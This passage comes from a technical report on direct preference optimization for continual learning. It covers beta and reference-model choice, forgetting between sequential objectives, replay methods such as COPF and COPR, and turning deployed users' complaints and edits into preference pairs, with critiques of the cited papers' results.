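A value of $\beta$ is easier to interpret as the gap it requires between the two log-ratios. If judges prefer the chosen response 75% of the time, DPO aims for a margin of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The gap then has to reach 11 at $\beta = 0.1$, 22 at 0.05 and 110 at 0.01. A gap of 11 is modest for a long response, at about 0.055 per token over 200 tokens.

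The settings in use range from 0.01 in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs to a default of 2.0 in Abas and colleagues' method, whose loss has an extra reward term. Gorbatovski and colleagues chose 0.05 for DPO on the Pythia models as the best compromise between quality and KL divergence. A value from one project therefore carries over to another only if the loss, the judge and the reference rule are similar.

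Papers also disagree about whether a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Chen and colleagues reverse the usual definition, so that a larger value means a weaker constraint. Fu and Xue use the standard loss but warn that a large $\beta$ can let the policy move too far. At the optimum of that loss, a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. The warning makes some sense for a short run, because the first gradient is proportional to $\beta$ and a larger value can move the policy faster at the start. Adam, the usual optimiser, cancels much of this effect by rescaling gradients.

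To choose $\beta$, a developer can train briefly at several values, such as 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, and measure both held-out quality and the KL divergence from the starting model. If two values give similar quality, the larger is safer because it keeps the model closer to its starting point. The trial should use the same reference rule as the real run and last for several replacements of the reference model, since a single round would not show how drift builds up. Liu and colleagues also describe $\beta$-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for each batch according to the reward differences in it. This saves some tuning but makes the overall limit on drift harder to work out.

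### Keeping the original model as a second check

A moving reference helps most when a fixed one limits useful changes or makes training unstable. The base Llama 3 model, which learned from other models' responses, gained about nine points from a moving reference. Lanchantin and colleagues also used a fixed reference in the maths runs where response length collapsed. Replacing the reference at each refresh takes few extra resources there, because the generator already holds the weights the reference needs.

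The risk grows with the number of updates, and the usual measurements can fail to show it. In the two-response example, the KL divergence between the policy and its current reference falls from 0.11 in the first round of replacement to 0.005 in the fifth. By then, the divergence from the starting model has risen to 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two responses. A developer who logs only the divergence from the current reference would see the policy changing less each round, as if training had almost stopped.

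Keeping the starting model solves this problem at little cost. Every few hundred steps, the developer samples responses to a fixed set of prompts from the current policy, scores them under both models, and averages

$$\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_0(y \mid x)$$

Each check can estimate the policy's KL divergence from the starting model by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the policy's log-probability minus the starting model's. The starting model's weights can stay on disk between checks, so they take up no memory during training. Using the policy's own samples matters because the log-ratios in the DPO loss cover only the responses in the preference pairs.

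If the divergence passes a chosen level, the developer can stop and inspect the changes, return to an earlier checkpoint, or raise $\beta$. The level should be set at the distance where held-out quality stopped improving in the trial runs, since the TR-DPO results show that some distance can help. This check only detects drift, so for training that continues without supervision, it is safer to include the starting model in the reference as well, with the half-and-half product or another fixed share. The policy can then still follow its recent versions, but its total movement is again limited when the judge has stable, slightly inconsistent preferences.

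If users' preferences really change, a permanent share for the starting model pulls against the new preference as strongly as against an error. The developer then has to decide when to replace the starting model, perhaps once a year after a full evaluation, instead of replacing it by default with every update.

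## Keeping earlier preferences while learning new ones

Keeping the starting model in the reference protects behaviour that the policy had before training began, but does little to protect what the policy learns during training. Suppose a developer trains on pairs about medical questions in March and pairs about summaries in April. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so an update that improves the summaries can also make the medical answers worse. April's loss does not measure this change because it contains no medical pairs. Using a copy of the policy from the end of March as the reference would not help much, because DPO would compare the policy with that copy only on April's pairs.

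Researchers call this loss "forgetting". It can happen when the domain of the data changes, as in this example, or when the objective changes, such as when judges who used to reward helpfulness start to reward caution.

### How much sequential DPO forgets

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another. They took two objectives from each of four datasets and trained on them in both orders. They used LoRA adapters, fixed public preference pairs and $\beta = 0.3$. The reference model for each stage was the model at the start of that stage.

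HH-RLHF has separate sets of prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF covers the same two objectives, but many of its harmlessness pairs compare a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, which gives a much stronger signal. HelpSteer2 supplied the objectives of verbosity (more detail) and coherence (clear organisation). UltraFeedback supplied instruction following and honesty, which mostly reward the same answers.

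Bhandari and colleagues always used the original model as the reference in testing, so that margins from different stages are comparable. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the policy favours the chosen response more strongly than the original model did, so a score of 50% means no overall change. All figures below are for the objective the model learned first.

| First objective, then second | Accuracy after stage 1 | Accuracy after stage 2 | Margin after stage 1 | Margin after stage 2 | Accuracy after training on the second objective alone |
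|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 0.93 | 0.71 | 41.1% |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 0.73 | 0.23 | 38.1% |
| HelpSteer2: verbose, coherent | 86.1% | 80.1% | 4.05 | 3.78 | 45.3% |
| HelpSteer2: coherent, verbose | 66.0% | 57.0% | 0.93 | 0.72 | 51.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 14.07 | 16.93 | 73.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 0.62 | 1.23 | 51.4% |
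| UltraFeedback: instructions, honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 8.20 | 15.11 | 85.8% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% | 5.33 | 13.11 | 84.3% |

Accuracy on the first objective fell by 6 to 11 points in five of the eight orders and rose slightly in the other three. It never fell back to 50%.

The two groups differ in the last column. In the three orders where the model retained the first objective, training on the second objective alone raised accuracy on the first to at least 73%. In the five where performance on the first objective declined, the same training left accuracy on it between 38% and 51%. So training on an objective that is merely unrelated to the old one seems to be enough to reduce performance on the old one. Eight runs with one random seed can't establish a rule, but they suggest a test that takes little compute. Before adding new data to a stream, a developer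 can train a copy of the original model on those data alone and measure its accuracy on the old pairs.

The average margin and accuracy in the table sometimes move in opposite directions. When the model learned harmlessness after helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF, its average margin on the helpfulness pairs doubled while accuracy fell by ten percentage points. Some pairs must have gained a great deal while many others lost a little. Bhandari and colleagues treat accuracy as the clearer sign of forgetting in this case. They also computed a margin from the average log-probability per token to reduce the effect of length. When the model learned coherence after verbosity, 61% of the verbosity pairs improved on this measure, although accuracy in the table fell from 86% to 80%.

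Averages also don't show which pairs changed. Bhandari and colleagues sorted the old pairs by how strongly the model preferred the chosen response after stage 1. When the model was trained on helpfulness and then harmlessness from HH-RLHF, the per-token margin fell by 0.093 on the quarter of pairs with the strongest preferences and did not fall on the weakest quarter. On UltraFeedback, the margin rose most on the strongest quarter. A developer who tests only a few difficult old pairs could therefore miss most of the loss.

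### What causes the loss

Bhandari and colleagues concluded that drift or the absence of old data explains the forgetting better than the old and new objectives pulling the weights in opposite directions, though they call the evidence suggestive. They computed both objectives' gradients during stage 2 and took the cosine of the angle between them, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The averages ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, so direct opposition is probably not the main cause.

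It may be weaker than that. The adapter has 84 million trainable weights, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.0001 in magnitude. A cosine of −0.007 is small but well above that level. The harm to the old objective at each step is proportional to the cosine, and on HH-RLHF it accumulates over about 281 updates.

They also compared the adapter's movement in stage 2 with its weights at the end of stage 1, and again found an angle close to 90 degrees. This test is flawed because it mostly compared the new update with random numbers, which are nearly at right angles to almost anything. A LoRA adapter consists of pairs of matrices, and one matrix in each pair normally starts from random numbers. This model's adapter has 224 of these random matrices, each adding about 32/3 to the squared length of the adapter when it is written as one long vector.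 The random numbers alone therefore have a length of about 48.9, and the adapters after stage 1 had lengths between 48.8 and 49.4.

The adapter forgot nothing on UltraFeedback, even though it moved furthest there, by 16% of its length against 9% on HH-RLHF. So a limit on movement alone, such as a larger $\beta$, can restrict harmless changes as much as harmful ones. The study scored only fixed responses, not ones the model wrote, so it is unclear how much these changes would affect the model's answers.

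### OFS-DPO: two adapters at different speeds

Qi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Online DPO*, designed a method for streams of preference data two years earlier. They took the idea from competition within a species and called the method online fast-slow chasing DPO, or OFS-DPO. It trains two LoRA adapters on the same pairs, on top of the same frozen model. The fast adapter has twice the learning rate of the slow one. Their losses are

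$$\mathcal{L}_F = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta_F) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{FS}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_S = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta_S) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{FS}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{FS}$ is a DPO loss with the fast adapter as the policy and the slow adapter as the reference. If $m_F$ and $m_S$ are the two adapters' ordinary margins on a pair, the frozen model cancels and

$$\mathcal{L}_{FS} = -\log\sigma(m_F - m_S)$$

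The fast adapter lowers this term by increasing its lead over the slow adapter. The term has the opposite sign in the slow adapter's loss, so training the slow adapter reduces that lead. Every $k$ steps (5 or 10 in most experiments), the program compares the plain DPO losses of the two adapters and swaps their roles if the slow one has the lower loss. At the end, the developer keeps the fast adapter.

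Differentiating the losses shows that the chase adds $\alpha\,\sigma(m_S - m_F)$ to the weight of each pair for both adapters, which always pushes the margin up. When the adapters have equal margins, the extra weight is $\alpha/2$. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the value Qi and colleagues used for summaries and dialogue, the chase raises the weight from 0.018 to 0.368 when both margins are 4. Training therefore continues on pairs that the policy has already learned, which Qi and colleagues consider an advantage.

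It also weakens the limit that the DPO loss places on the margin. When judges prefer the chosen response 75% of the time, $\alpha = 0.7$ and level adapters raise the target margin from 1.1 to 2.5, which would be right if judges preferred that response 92.5% of the time. When judges agree more than about 79% of the time, there is no finite target, and only the length of training and the learning rate limit the margin. Fast-moving average references have a similar effect.

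The first experiments used one task at a time. Each model had LoRA matrices of rank 16 (the rank sets the adapter's size). GPT-4 compared each model's output with the preferred response in the dataset over five trials. The entries are win rates from these comparisons.

| Task | Fine-tuned start | PPO | DPO | OFS-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 0.307 | 0.358 | 0.488 | 0.568 |
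| Reddit summaries | 0.128 | 0.136 | 0.194 | 0.223 |
| Dialogue | 0.132 | 0.147 | 0.192 | 0.231 |

The largest gain is eight points, on film reviews. On summaries, the gain is three points and the reported error ranges overlap. With $\alpha$ set to 0, which leaves two separate adapters and the swap, the win rate on film reviews was about 50%, close to that of ordinary DPO. Most of the gain there therefore comes from the extra term. This term makes updates larger, and the fast adapter also has a higher learning rate, so the natural comparison would be ordinary DPO with a higher learning rate, which Qi and colleagues don't report.

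Despite the title, the "stream" in these experiments is a fixed dataset read once in order. The policy generates none of the responses it learns from, so in this report's terms the method is offline DPO with a modified loss. The results may be evidence about learning speed, but because the task never changes during the run, they can't show how well the method adapts to new preferences.

### The regret theorem

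Qi and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument based on regret, which is the final model's average loss over the stream minus the average loss of the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight. Their theorem gives a lower bound on regret and states that using two adapters reduces this bound by $(1 - 1/T)Gd$, where $T$ is the number of samples, $G$ is the largest possible gradient and $d$ is the furthest the weights can move.

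The OFS-DPO paper presents its smaller lower bound on regret as a theoretical advantage, but a lower bound doesn't cap regret. If one method's regret is at least 0.3 and another's is at least 0.2, the second could still have a regret of 0.5. Showing that OFS-DPO is better would require an upper bound.

Even as a lower bound, the theorem rules out almost nothing. The loss on the first pair is 0.69, and for 1,000 samples and a probability of about 90%, the formula subtracts roughly 3.1 for sampling error alone. The bound is therefore negative. Regret by this definition can't be negative, so the bound holds for any method. The proof also assumes that the DPO loss never exceeds 0.69, which fails whenever a pair moves the wrong way.

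### COFS-DPO: combining adapters from two domains

The cross-domain version, COFS-DPO, is the part meant to prevent forgetting. The developer trains with OFS-DPO on the first domain, then saves the fast adapter $\theta_1$ and a random sample of the pairs. The same procedure on the second domain gives $\theta_2$ and another sample. Finally, a search over the stored samples finds the two weights between 0 and 1 for which

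$$\theta = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2$$

performs best across both domains.

Qi and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries, with posts about relationships as the first domain and posts from 28 other categories as the second. A reward model trained on all the preference data scored the summaries. The table compares COFS-DPO with ordinary DPO and with CPPO, a version of PPO for continual learning. CPPO was the strongest PPO-based method on the first domain at the end of training. All results are for rank 16.

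| Model and method | First domain, after stage 1 | First domain, at the end | Second domain, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, DPO | 5.750 | 5.773 | 4.785 |
| GPT-2 small, CPPO | 5.059 | 5.410 | 4.629 |
| GPT-2 small, COFS-DPO | 5.756 | 6.398 | 5.641 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 5.809 | 5.816 | 5.473 |
| Llama 3 8B, CPPO | 5.121 | 5.449 | 5.318 |
| Llama 3 8B, COFS-DPO | 5.867 | 7.285 | 7.094 |

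COFS-DPO has by far the best final scores, and the differences are several times the reported error ranges. But preventing forgetting can't explain these differences, because ordinary DPO's score on the first domain also rose, from 5.750 to 5.773, while it learned the second. All nine methods in the comparison improved on the first domain in this way, as one might expect when both domains consist of Reddit summaries. The paper's forgetting score is the early result minus the final one, so COFS-DPO's −0.642 is an improvement.

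The two-speed training doesn't seem to be the cause of the advantage either, because the advantage appeared only after stage 1. At the end of that stage, when only OFS-DPO had run, the score was 5.756, against 5.750 for ordinary DPO.

One possible cause is the size of the combined update. Ordinary DPO used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a hundredth of the rate Bhandari and colleagues used for their adapters, and its scores suggest that the second stage barely changed the model. Such a small change limits both forgetting and learning. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ need not sum to 1, so adding two adapters at nearly full strength could simply make a larger change in a useful direction.

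Qi and colleagues describe the second adapter's starting point in two ways, and the difference affects what COFS-DPO combines. In describing the experiment, they report initialising the model again before the second domain. In that case the second adapter never learned the first domain's preferences, so it could not forget them, and COFS-DPO merges two adapters that were each trained on one domain. Their written algorithm instead starts the second adapter from the first. Then $\theta_2 = \theta_1 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change made in the second domain, and the combination becomes $(w_1 + w_2)\theta_1 + w_2\delta$. With both weights at 0.9, it would multiply the first domain's update by 1.8. Under either description, the experiment lacks a control that fits the same two weights to a pair of ordinary DPO adapters.

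The search needs few stored samples. With GPT-2 small, storing 100 samples gave final scores of 5.99 and 5.16 on the two domains, and storing 500 gave 6.40 and 5.64. Storing 1,000 or 2,000 did not improve the scores further, perhaps because the search fits only two numbers.

Separate adapters are still useful in practice because they leave the older preferences unchanged on disk, so a developer can remove a bad month of feedback by setting the weight of that month's adapter to 0. This works only if each adapter started from the same model. A long stream would also need a rule for limiting the number of adapters.

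### Replay of old pairs

The simplest protection against forgetting is replay, in which the developer stores a sample of old preference pairs and mixes them into later training. DPO's weighting suits replay well, because a stored pair hardly affects training while its margin stays large, but counteracts later updates if they reduce that margin.

This works only if the margin uses the old reference model, since replacing the reference resets the margin to 0 whether or not the policy has forgotten anything. Saving the old reference's log-probabilities for the two responses with each pair solves this, and requires storing only two numbers per pair instead of keeping a second model.

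Replay in ordinary DPO can also overshoot, because a stored pair with a single fixed label sets no limit on the margin. Continual Optimal Policy Fitting (COPF), a method from Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2023), gives each pair a finite target. It uses the formula for the optimal policy, but only over the responses that judges have ranked for a prompt:

$$P_t^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{t-1}(y' \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

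Here $\pi_{t-1}$ is the policy before task $t$. The normalising constant $Z(x)$ cancels because the sum covers only the ranked responses. In one version, the better response in a pair gets a reward of 0.5 and the worse one −0.5. If the old policy gave them equal probability and $\beta = 1$, the target is 73% for the better response and 27% for the worse one. The method trains the policy to match the target split and saves that split for 1% of the prompts. During later tasks, the loss pulls the policy back towards the saved split on those prompts, whether its preference for the better response has strengthened or weakened.

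Zhang and colleagues trained models on helpful and harmless dialogue, Reddit summaries and positive film reviews, one task after another. They measured forgetting by backward transfer, the average change in the score on each earlier task from when the model finished learning it to the end of training. COPF scored +0.007, and DPO with a similar penalty on old data scored −0.026. COPF's final average was 0.864 and DPO's was 0.848, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the paper's running averages imply that COPF was behind over the first two tasks, at about 0.84 against 0.87, so its scores had less room to fall. The paper gives no error ranges for these figures.

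### Constraints on old preferences, and preference collapse

*COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a later method from the same lead researcher, replaces the penalty with a constraint. It measures how far the policy is from the saved target on each old task, using the average squared difference between log-probabilities. The distance at the start of a new task becomes the limit. The weight on an old task rises when its distance exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is back within it, so the developer doesn't have to choose a fixed balance between old and new tasks.

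COPR also aims to prevent preference collapse, in which a policy puts nearly all its probability on the majority's choice and minority preferences disappear, by keeping rewards small. For a pair, the rewards are $+r$ and $-r$, where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1 with a mean of one third.

The researchers trained Llama-7B on the same three tasks and stored 5% of the old data for the methods using ordinary replay. Comparing the versions of COPR in the table shows what each of its parts contributes.

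| Method | Average final score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| COPR without constraints on old tasks | 0.712 | −0.056 |
| COPR with ordinary replay | 0.752 | −0.025 |
| COPR with a fixed weight on old tasks | 0.759 | −0.028 |
| COPR | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| DPO with replay | 0.758 | −0.024 |
| RRHF with replay | 0.725 | −0.011 |

Ordinary replay cut COPR's forgetting by more than half, but with it COPR did no better than DPO, so COPR's advantage depends on the adjustable constraint. RRHF, which stops training on a pair once the better response is more probable, forgot the least but had one of the lowest final scores. Backward transfer should therefore be reported with a final score, because a method can always forget less by learning less.

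Retraining on all the old and new data with reinforcement learning gave an average of 0.786, not far above COPR's. A developer who can keep and reuse all the data gets most of the benefit without a special method.

The evidence on collapse is less direct. In the output of DPO with replay, 42% of two-word sequences were distinct, against 66% for COPR and 69% for human text. Human raters and GPT-4 also marked the DPO model down for coherence, a score that included repetition. These results show that DPO's wording became repetitive, but not whether minority preferences survived, because even varied wording can reflect only the majority's view. Testing whether they survived would require prompts on which known groups of people disagree.

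### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

It is hard to tell from these experiments whether DPO forgets less than fine-tuning on good answers alone. In the COPR comparison, backward transfer was −0.043 for plain fine-tuning and −0.024 for DPO, but only DPO used replay. Fine-tuning with DER++, which also uses stored data, forgot slightly less than DPO, at −0.018, though DPO had the higher final average, 0.758 against 0.743.

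In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested retention on a much larger scale, across a whole training process. They adapted the open model Qwen3.5-397B to legal, tax and journalistic work, updating all its weights, and report that this almost eliminated forgetting. Their average benchmark score rose from 73.0 to 78.5, and their score for handling long documents rose from 53.0 to 75.3. But scores fell from 43.9 to 39.9 for coding, from 76.2 to 73.7 for factual accuracy, and from 66.7 to 60.3 on a measure of robustness.

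Snowdon, a related model made by retraining the same Qwen model to follow a chosen set of values, lost more. Its political neutrality score rose from 51.5 to 85.3, while robustness fell to 42.2 and the score on adversarial tests fell from 95.9 to 78.8. These figures reflect the whole course of training, so they don't isolate the effect of DPO. Developers should still look at separate scores for old abilities, because Thomson's rising average would have hidden its losses in coding and robustness.

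### When the preference itself has changed

All these measures count any move away from an old label as a loss, which can be wrong for a stream of feedback because preferences can change. If users wanted long answers in January and want short ones in June, the updated policy should do worse on January's pairs.

None of the experiments above tests this situation. Bhandari and colleagues found no pairs with reversed labels in their HH-RLHF data, and under 1% of the prompts appeared in both sets. The COPF and COPR experiments moved between different tasks. The old preferences therefore remained valid throughout.

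The methods would react very differently if a preference really reversed. Suppose that, for one kind of prompt, 5% of the training pairs are replayed ones with the old label and 95% are new ones with the opposite label. The DPO loss would be lowest at a margin of $\log 19$, or about 2.9, in the new direction, so replay would barely slow the change. COPR's constraint is useful while an old preference holds, but it would do harm here, because the change would violate it and COPR would raise the weight on the old pairs until the policy moved back.

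A developer can tell whether a policy has forgotten earlier preferences or the preferences themselves have changed by asking current judges to relabel a sample of old pairs without seeing the original labels. Judges disagree even when preferences are stable, so the developer also needs to know how often two judges disagree in the same week. Suppose they disagree on 25% of pairs, and the policy's agreement with January's labels has fallen from 80% to 70%. If June's judges reverse about 25% of 200 January labels, preferences have probably not changed and the policy has forgotten some of what it learned. If they reverse 40%, the difference is well beyond sampling error, so preferences have probably changed and the policy's agreement with June's labels becomes the relevant score.

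The developer can also use the new labels to decide which stored pairs to keep. Pairs that current judges confirm can stay in replay. Where judges now mostly disagree with the old labels for a kind of prompt, the developer should relabel those pairs or remove them. One reversed label is weak evidence, so it makes sense to decide by groups of similar prompts. If the judge is a reward model or a language model, the developer can store only the prompts and have the current policy write new responses for the judge to label. This keeps replay on-policy, but the judge's preferences must be up to date.

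Labels can also change because different people are supplying them. If most January users were lawyers and most June users are students, an answer the lawyers liked may still be right for lawyers. The developer needs to compare labels within each group before removing old pairs.

A model should keep some preferences even if users reverse them. If users start choosing answers that reveal private information, the new labels would reflect a real change in preference, but a developer may still refuse to follow it. The earlier pairs that favour withholding such information belong in a separate protected set that new feedback can't relabel, and a constraint like COPR's suits them well.

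## Learning from the people who use a deployed model

DPO needs two responses to one prompt, but a person using a chatbot normally sees only one. They may copy it, complain about it, rephrase the prompt or close the window, but none of these actions compares it with another response. A product can show two answers and ask for a choice, but this interrupts people. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users will give explicit feedback.

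Users reveal much more in the conversation itself. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests. Another 26.5% retried a request with feedback on the answer, 4.8% retried it without feedback, and only 1.25% expressed praise. A developer therefore has many candidates for the rejected response in a preference pair but very few for the chosen one.

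Even finding the feedback is error-prone. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4o-mini's. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any.

### Turning behaviour into pairs

Each kind of behaviour supplies part of a pair, and the developer has to fill in the rest.

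| What the user does | Chosen response | Rejected response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two answers | The one picked | The other | Few people take part |
| Edits the answer | The edited text | The original | The policy didn't write the chosen response |
| Complains or corrects | A new answer that uses the complaint | The original | Nobody confirms that the new answer is better |
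| Rephrases the request | An answer to the clearer wording | The original | The first wording may have been at fault |
| Clicks thumbs down | A new sample | The original | The click gives no direction |
| Clicks thumbs up | The original | A new sample | The new sample may be better |
| Gives no feedback | The best-scored of several samples | The worst-scored | A model supplies the preference |

Both responses in a pair must answer the same prompt, or $Z(x)$ would not cancel from the loss. An answer written after a complaint responds to a longer conversation, so the developer removes the complaint and trains on both responses under the original request. The policy then learns to give the corrected answer before anyone complains. For thumbs up and down, developers can also use Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad rather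 than pairs.

Edits come closest to a natural pair. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, worked out when such pairs fit the Bradley-Terry model. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user changes $y$ into $y'$. They assume that

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

If the ideal policy makes the second version four times as probable as the first, users must be four times as likely to change the first into the second as the second into the first. The model could have written either version in the pair. Comparing the probabilities of these two cases gives a logistic function of the difference in log-ratios, as DPO requires.

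DPO learns nothing from the answers people were happiest with, the ones they left unedited. The "edited" and original texts are identical, so the margin is 0 and the gradient vanishes. Ordinary fine-tuning on the final text does use these answers, and a developer can also treat the amount of editing as a penalty in reinforcement learning. In tests with simulated users, Misra and colleagues did better by combining these signals than by relying on any one of them.

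A complaint can also contain several kinds of feedback. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into requirements that any good answer must meet, refinements that suit only some situations, and material that should not change the model. In their example, a factual correction is a requirement, a request for a kitchen analogy is a refinement, and a request for an unrelated poem gives no information about the original answer. They train separate LoRA adapters on the requirements and the refinements, using a form of self-distillation instead of DPO. The same division would help with DPO pairs, because a chosen response that includes the analogy trains the policy to offer kitchen analogies to everyone.

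Such cases are common. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They had a language model judge whether real complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions in a sample.

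### DRIFT: complaints as rejected responses

DRIFT uses the most plentiful signal directly. The answer that a user complained about becomes the rejected response, and the current policy writes the chosen one. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters in four steps:

1. Take the complaints from WildFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 labelled WildChat users as dissatisfied in 12% of conversations and satisfied in 5%.
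2. Train first on 491 pairs in which a complaint led to a revised answer that satisfied the user.
3. Show the policy each conversation with the complaint and an instruction to improve, and sample a new response. Pair it with the logged answer.
4. Make one pass of DPO over the pairs with $\beta = 0.1$, then return to step 3 with the updated policy.

In the comparison method, iterative DPO, the policy wrote both responses in each pair. It wrote the chosen response after seeing the complaint and the rejected one without seeing it. The table gives scores after two rounds on the full data. WildBench scores answers to difficult requests from real users, and the AlpacaEval 2 columns give win rates before and after correction for length.

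| Training | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval, 7B | Corrected, 7B | AlpacaEval, 14B | Corrected, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.7 | 55.1 | 37.7 | 39.7 | 36.7 | 43.6 |
| First 491 pairs only | 49.1 | 54.9 | 42.7 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 45.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 46.2 | 51.4 | 35.8 | 37.1 | 32.9 | 37.9 |
| DRIFT | 51.7 | 58.3 | 46.6 | 42.7 | 45.3 | 44.9 |

DRIFT's raw AlpacaEval gain of nine points at each size shrinks after the correction to 3.0 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger. Most of the corrected gain comes from the first 491 pairs. Two rounds of training on all the complaints then raised the smaller model's corrected score by 0.7 points and lowered the larger model's by 0.9. Answers on WildBench also became 10% and 22% longer. The WildBench gains of about three points are better evidence for the method, since the 491 pairs barely changed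 that score.

The gap between DRIFT and iterative DPO depends partly on the hint in the prompt. Without the hint, which contains the complaint and the instruction to improve, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.0 on WildBench with DRIFT and 49.7 with iterative DPO, so the gap fell from 5.5 points to 1.4. With the hint, DRIFT's score peaked at 52.5 in the fourth of five rounds and fell to 51.2 in the fifth. DRIFT raised Gemma 3 12B's score from 60.8 to 61.7 in the first round, but most of that gain was lost in the second.

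A larger doubt is whether the users' complaints produced the gains. The users were complaining about ChatGPT, so the rejected responses contain an older model's mistakes, which Qwen might never make. DRIFT also assumes that every new response is better than the old one. DPO could raise the scores simply by moving Qwen further from the older model's style, whatever the users had said. Results on UltraFeedback make this more plausible, because DRIFT still reached 50.3 and 59.3 on WildBench using answers from several models that GPT-4 had scored and no user had complained about. Repeating the experiment with ChatGPT answers that nobody complained about would show how much the complaints contribute.

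Wang and colleagues also prove that DRIFT's training signal doesn't vanish, but they assume that a fixed share of pairs keeps a weight above some minimum. Because the signal vanishes when those weights shrink, they assume most of what they set out to prove.

### Rewriting answers for a particular user

Jin and colleagues also started from WildChat, but they kept only the users' messages and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate new assistant replies that fit the surrounding conversation. The preference pairs therefore contain the policy's own text, but the complaining user never saw the rejected reply.

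A language model first summarises each user's past conversations in a short profile, which might include a liking for statistics or a dislike of long answers. The DPO loss treats the profile as part of the prompt, so the policy can learn to give brief answers to a user who prefers them without giving them to everyone. The researchers then made preference pairs in two ways.

When a user gave feedback, Llama rewrote its reply to follow it, and the rewrite became the chosen response. A reward model that also took the user's profile as input filtered out rewrites that scored below the original, and a further filter removed poor-quality examples. These pairs were used for offline DPO. When there was no feedback, the policy generated 64 responses, and the same reward model selected the best and worst for online DPO, with $\beta = 0.01$.

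The evaluation used the held-out last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original. The win rates are for the policy when it was given only the conversation.

| Training | Fit to the user | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites made without the feedback | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
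| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Reward model without profiles | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Reward model with profiles | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

Guided rewrites raised the overall win rate by 19.5 points, but rewriting without the feedback raised it by 13.8, so the feedback contributed 5.7 points. Profiles contributed 3.4 points when there was no feedback, and had a bigger effect on fit to the user. Ten human participants, who compared 50 answers each, preferred the two trained models to the starting model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, but this doesn't separate the users' contribution from other sources of improvement.

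Guided rewrites improved the user-based evaluation by 23.4 points with the filters on and only 2.5 without them. Jin and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to poor prompts, harmful requests and feedback that contradicts the user's earlier requests. But filtering also removes pairs where the reward model is wrong and the user is right, so much of the final preference comes from the reward model.

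In another experiment, on mathematics, average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The users were simulated and only pointed to the faulty step, without correcting it. This feedback is much cleaner than a chat log because the people who originally checked the solutions had marked where the errors were.

### One comparison per update

A single user supplies few comparisons, so a method that adapts to one person must use them efficiently. In *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) present MPG-DPO, which collects one comparison per round and takes one DPO step on it, with a frozen reference model.

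In each round the policy writes eight responses. A small statistical model predicts their scores for correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning, and the method uses the user's past choices to work out which comparisons would be redundant. Suppose the user once chose an answer that was 0.2 better on correctness and 0.1 worse on clarity. That choice shows that the user would also prefer an answer that was 0.4 better on correctness and 0.2 worse on clarity, but it doesn't show whether they would prefer one that was 0.1 better and 0.2 worse. The method drops any response that another one confidently beats under every known preference. It then picks the pair of remaining responses on which those preferences disagree most strongly.

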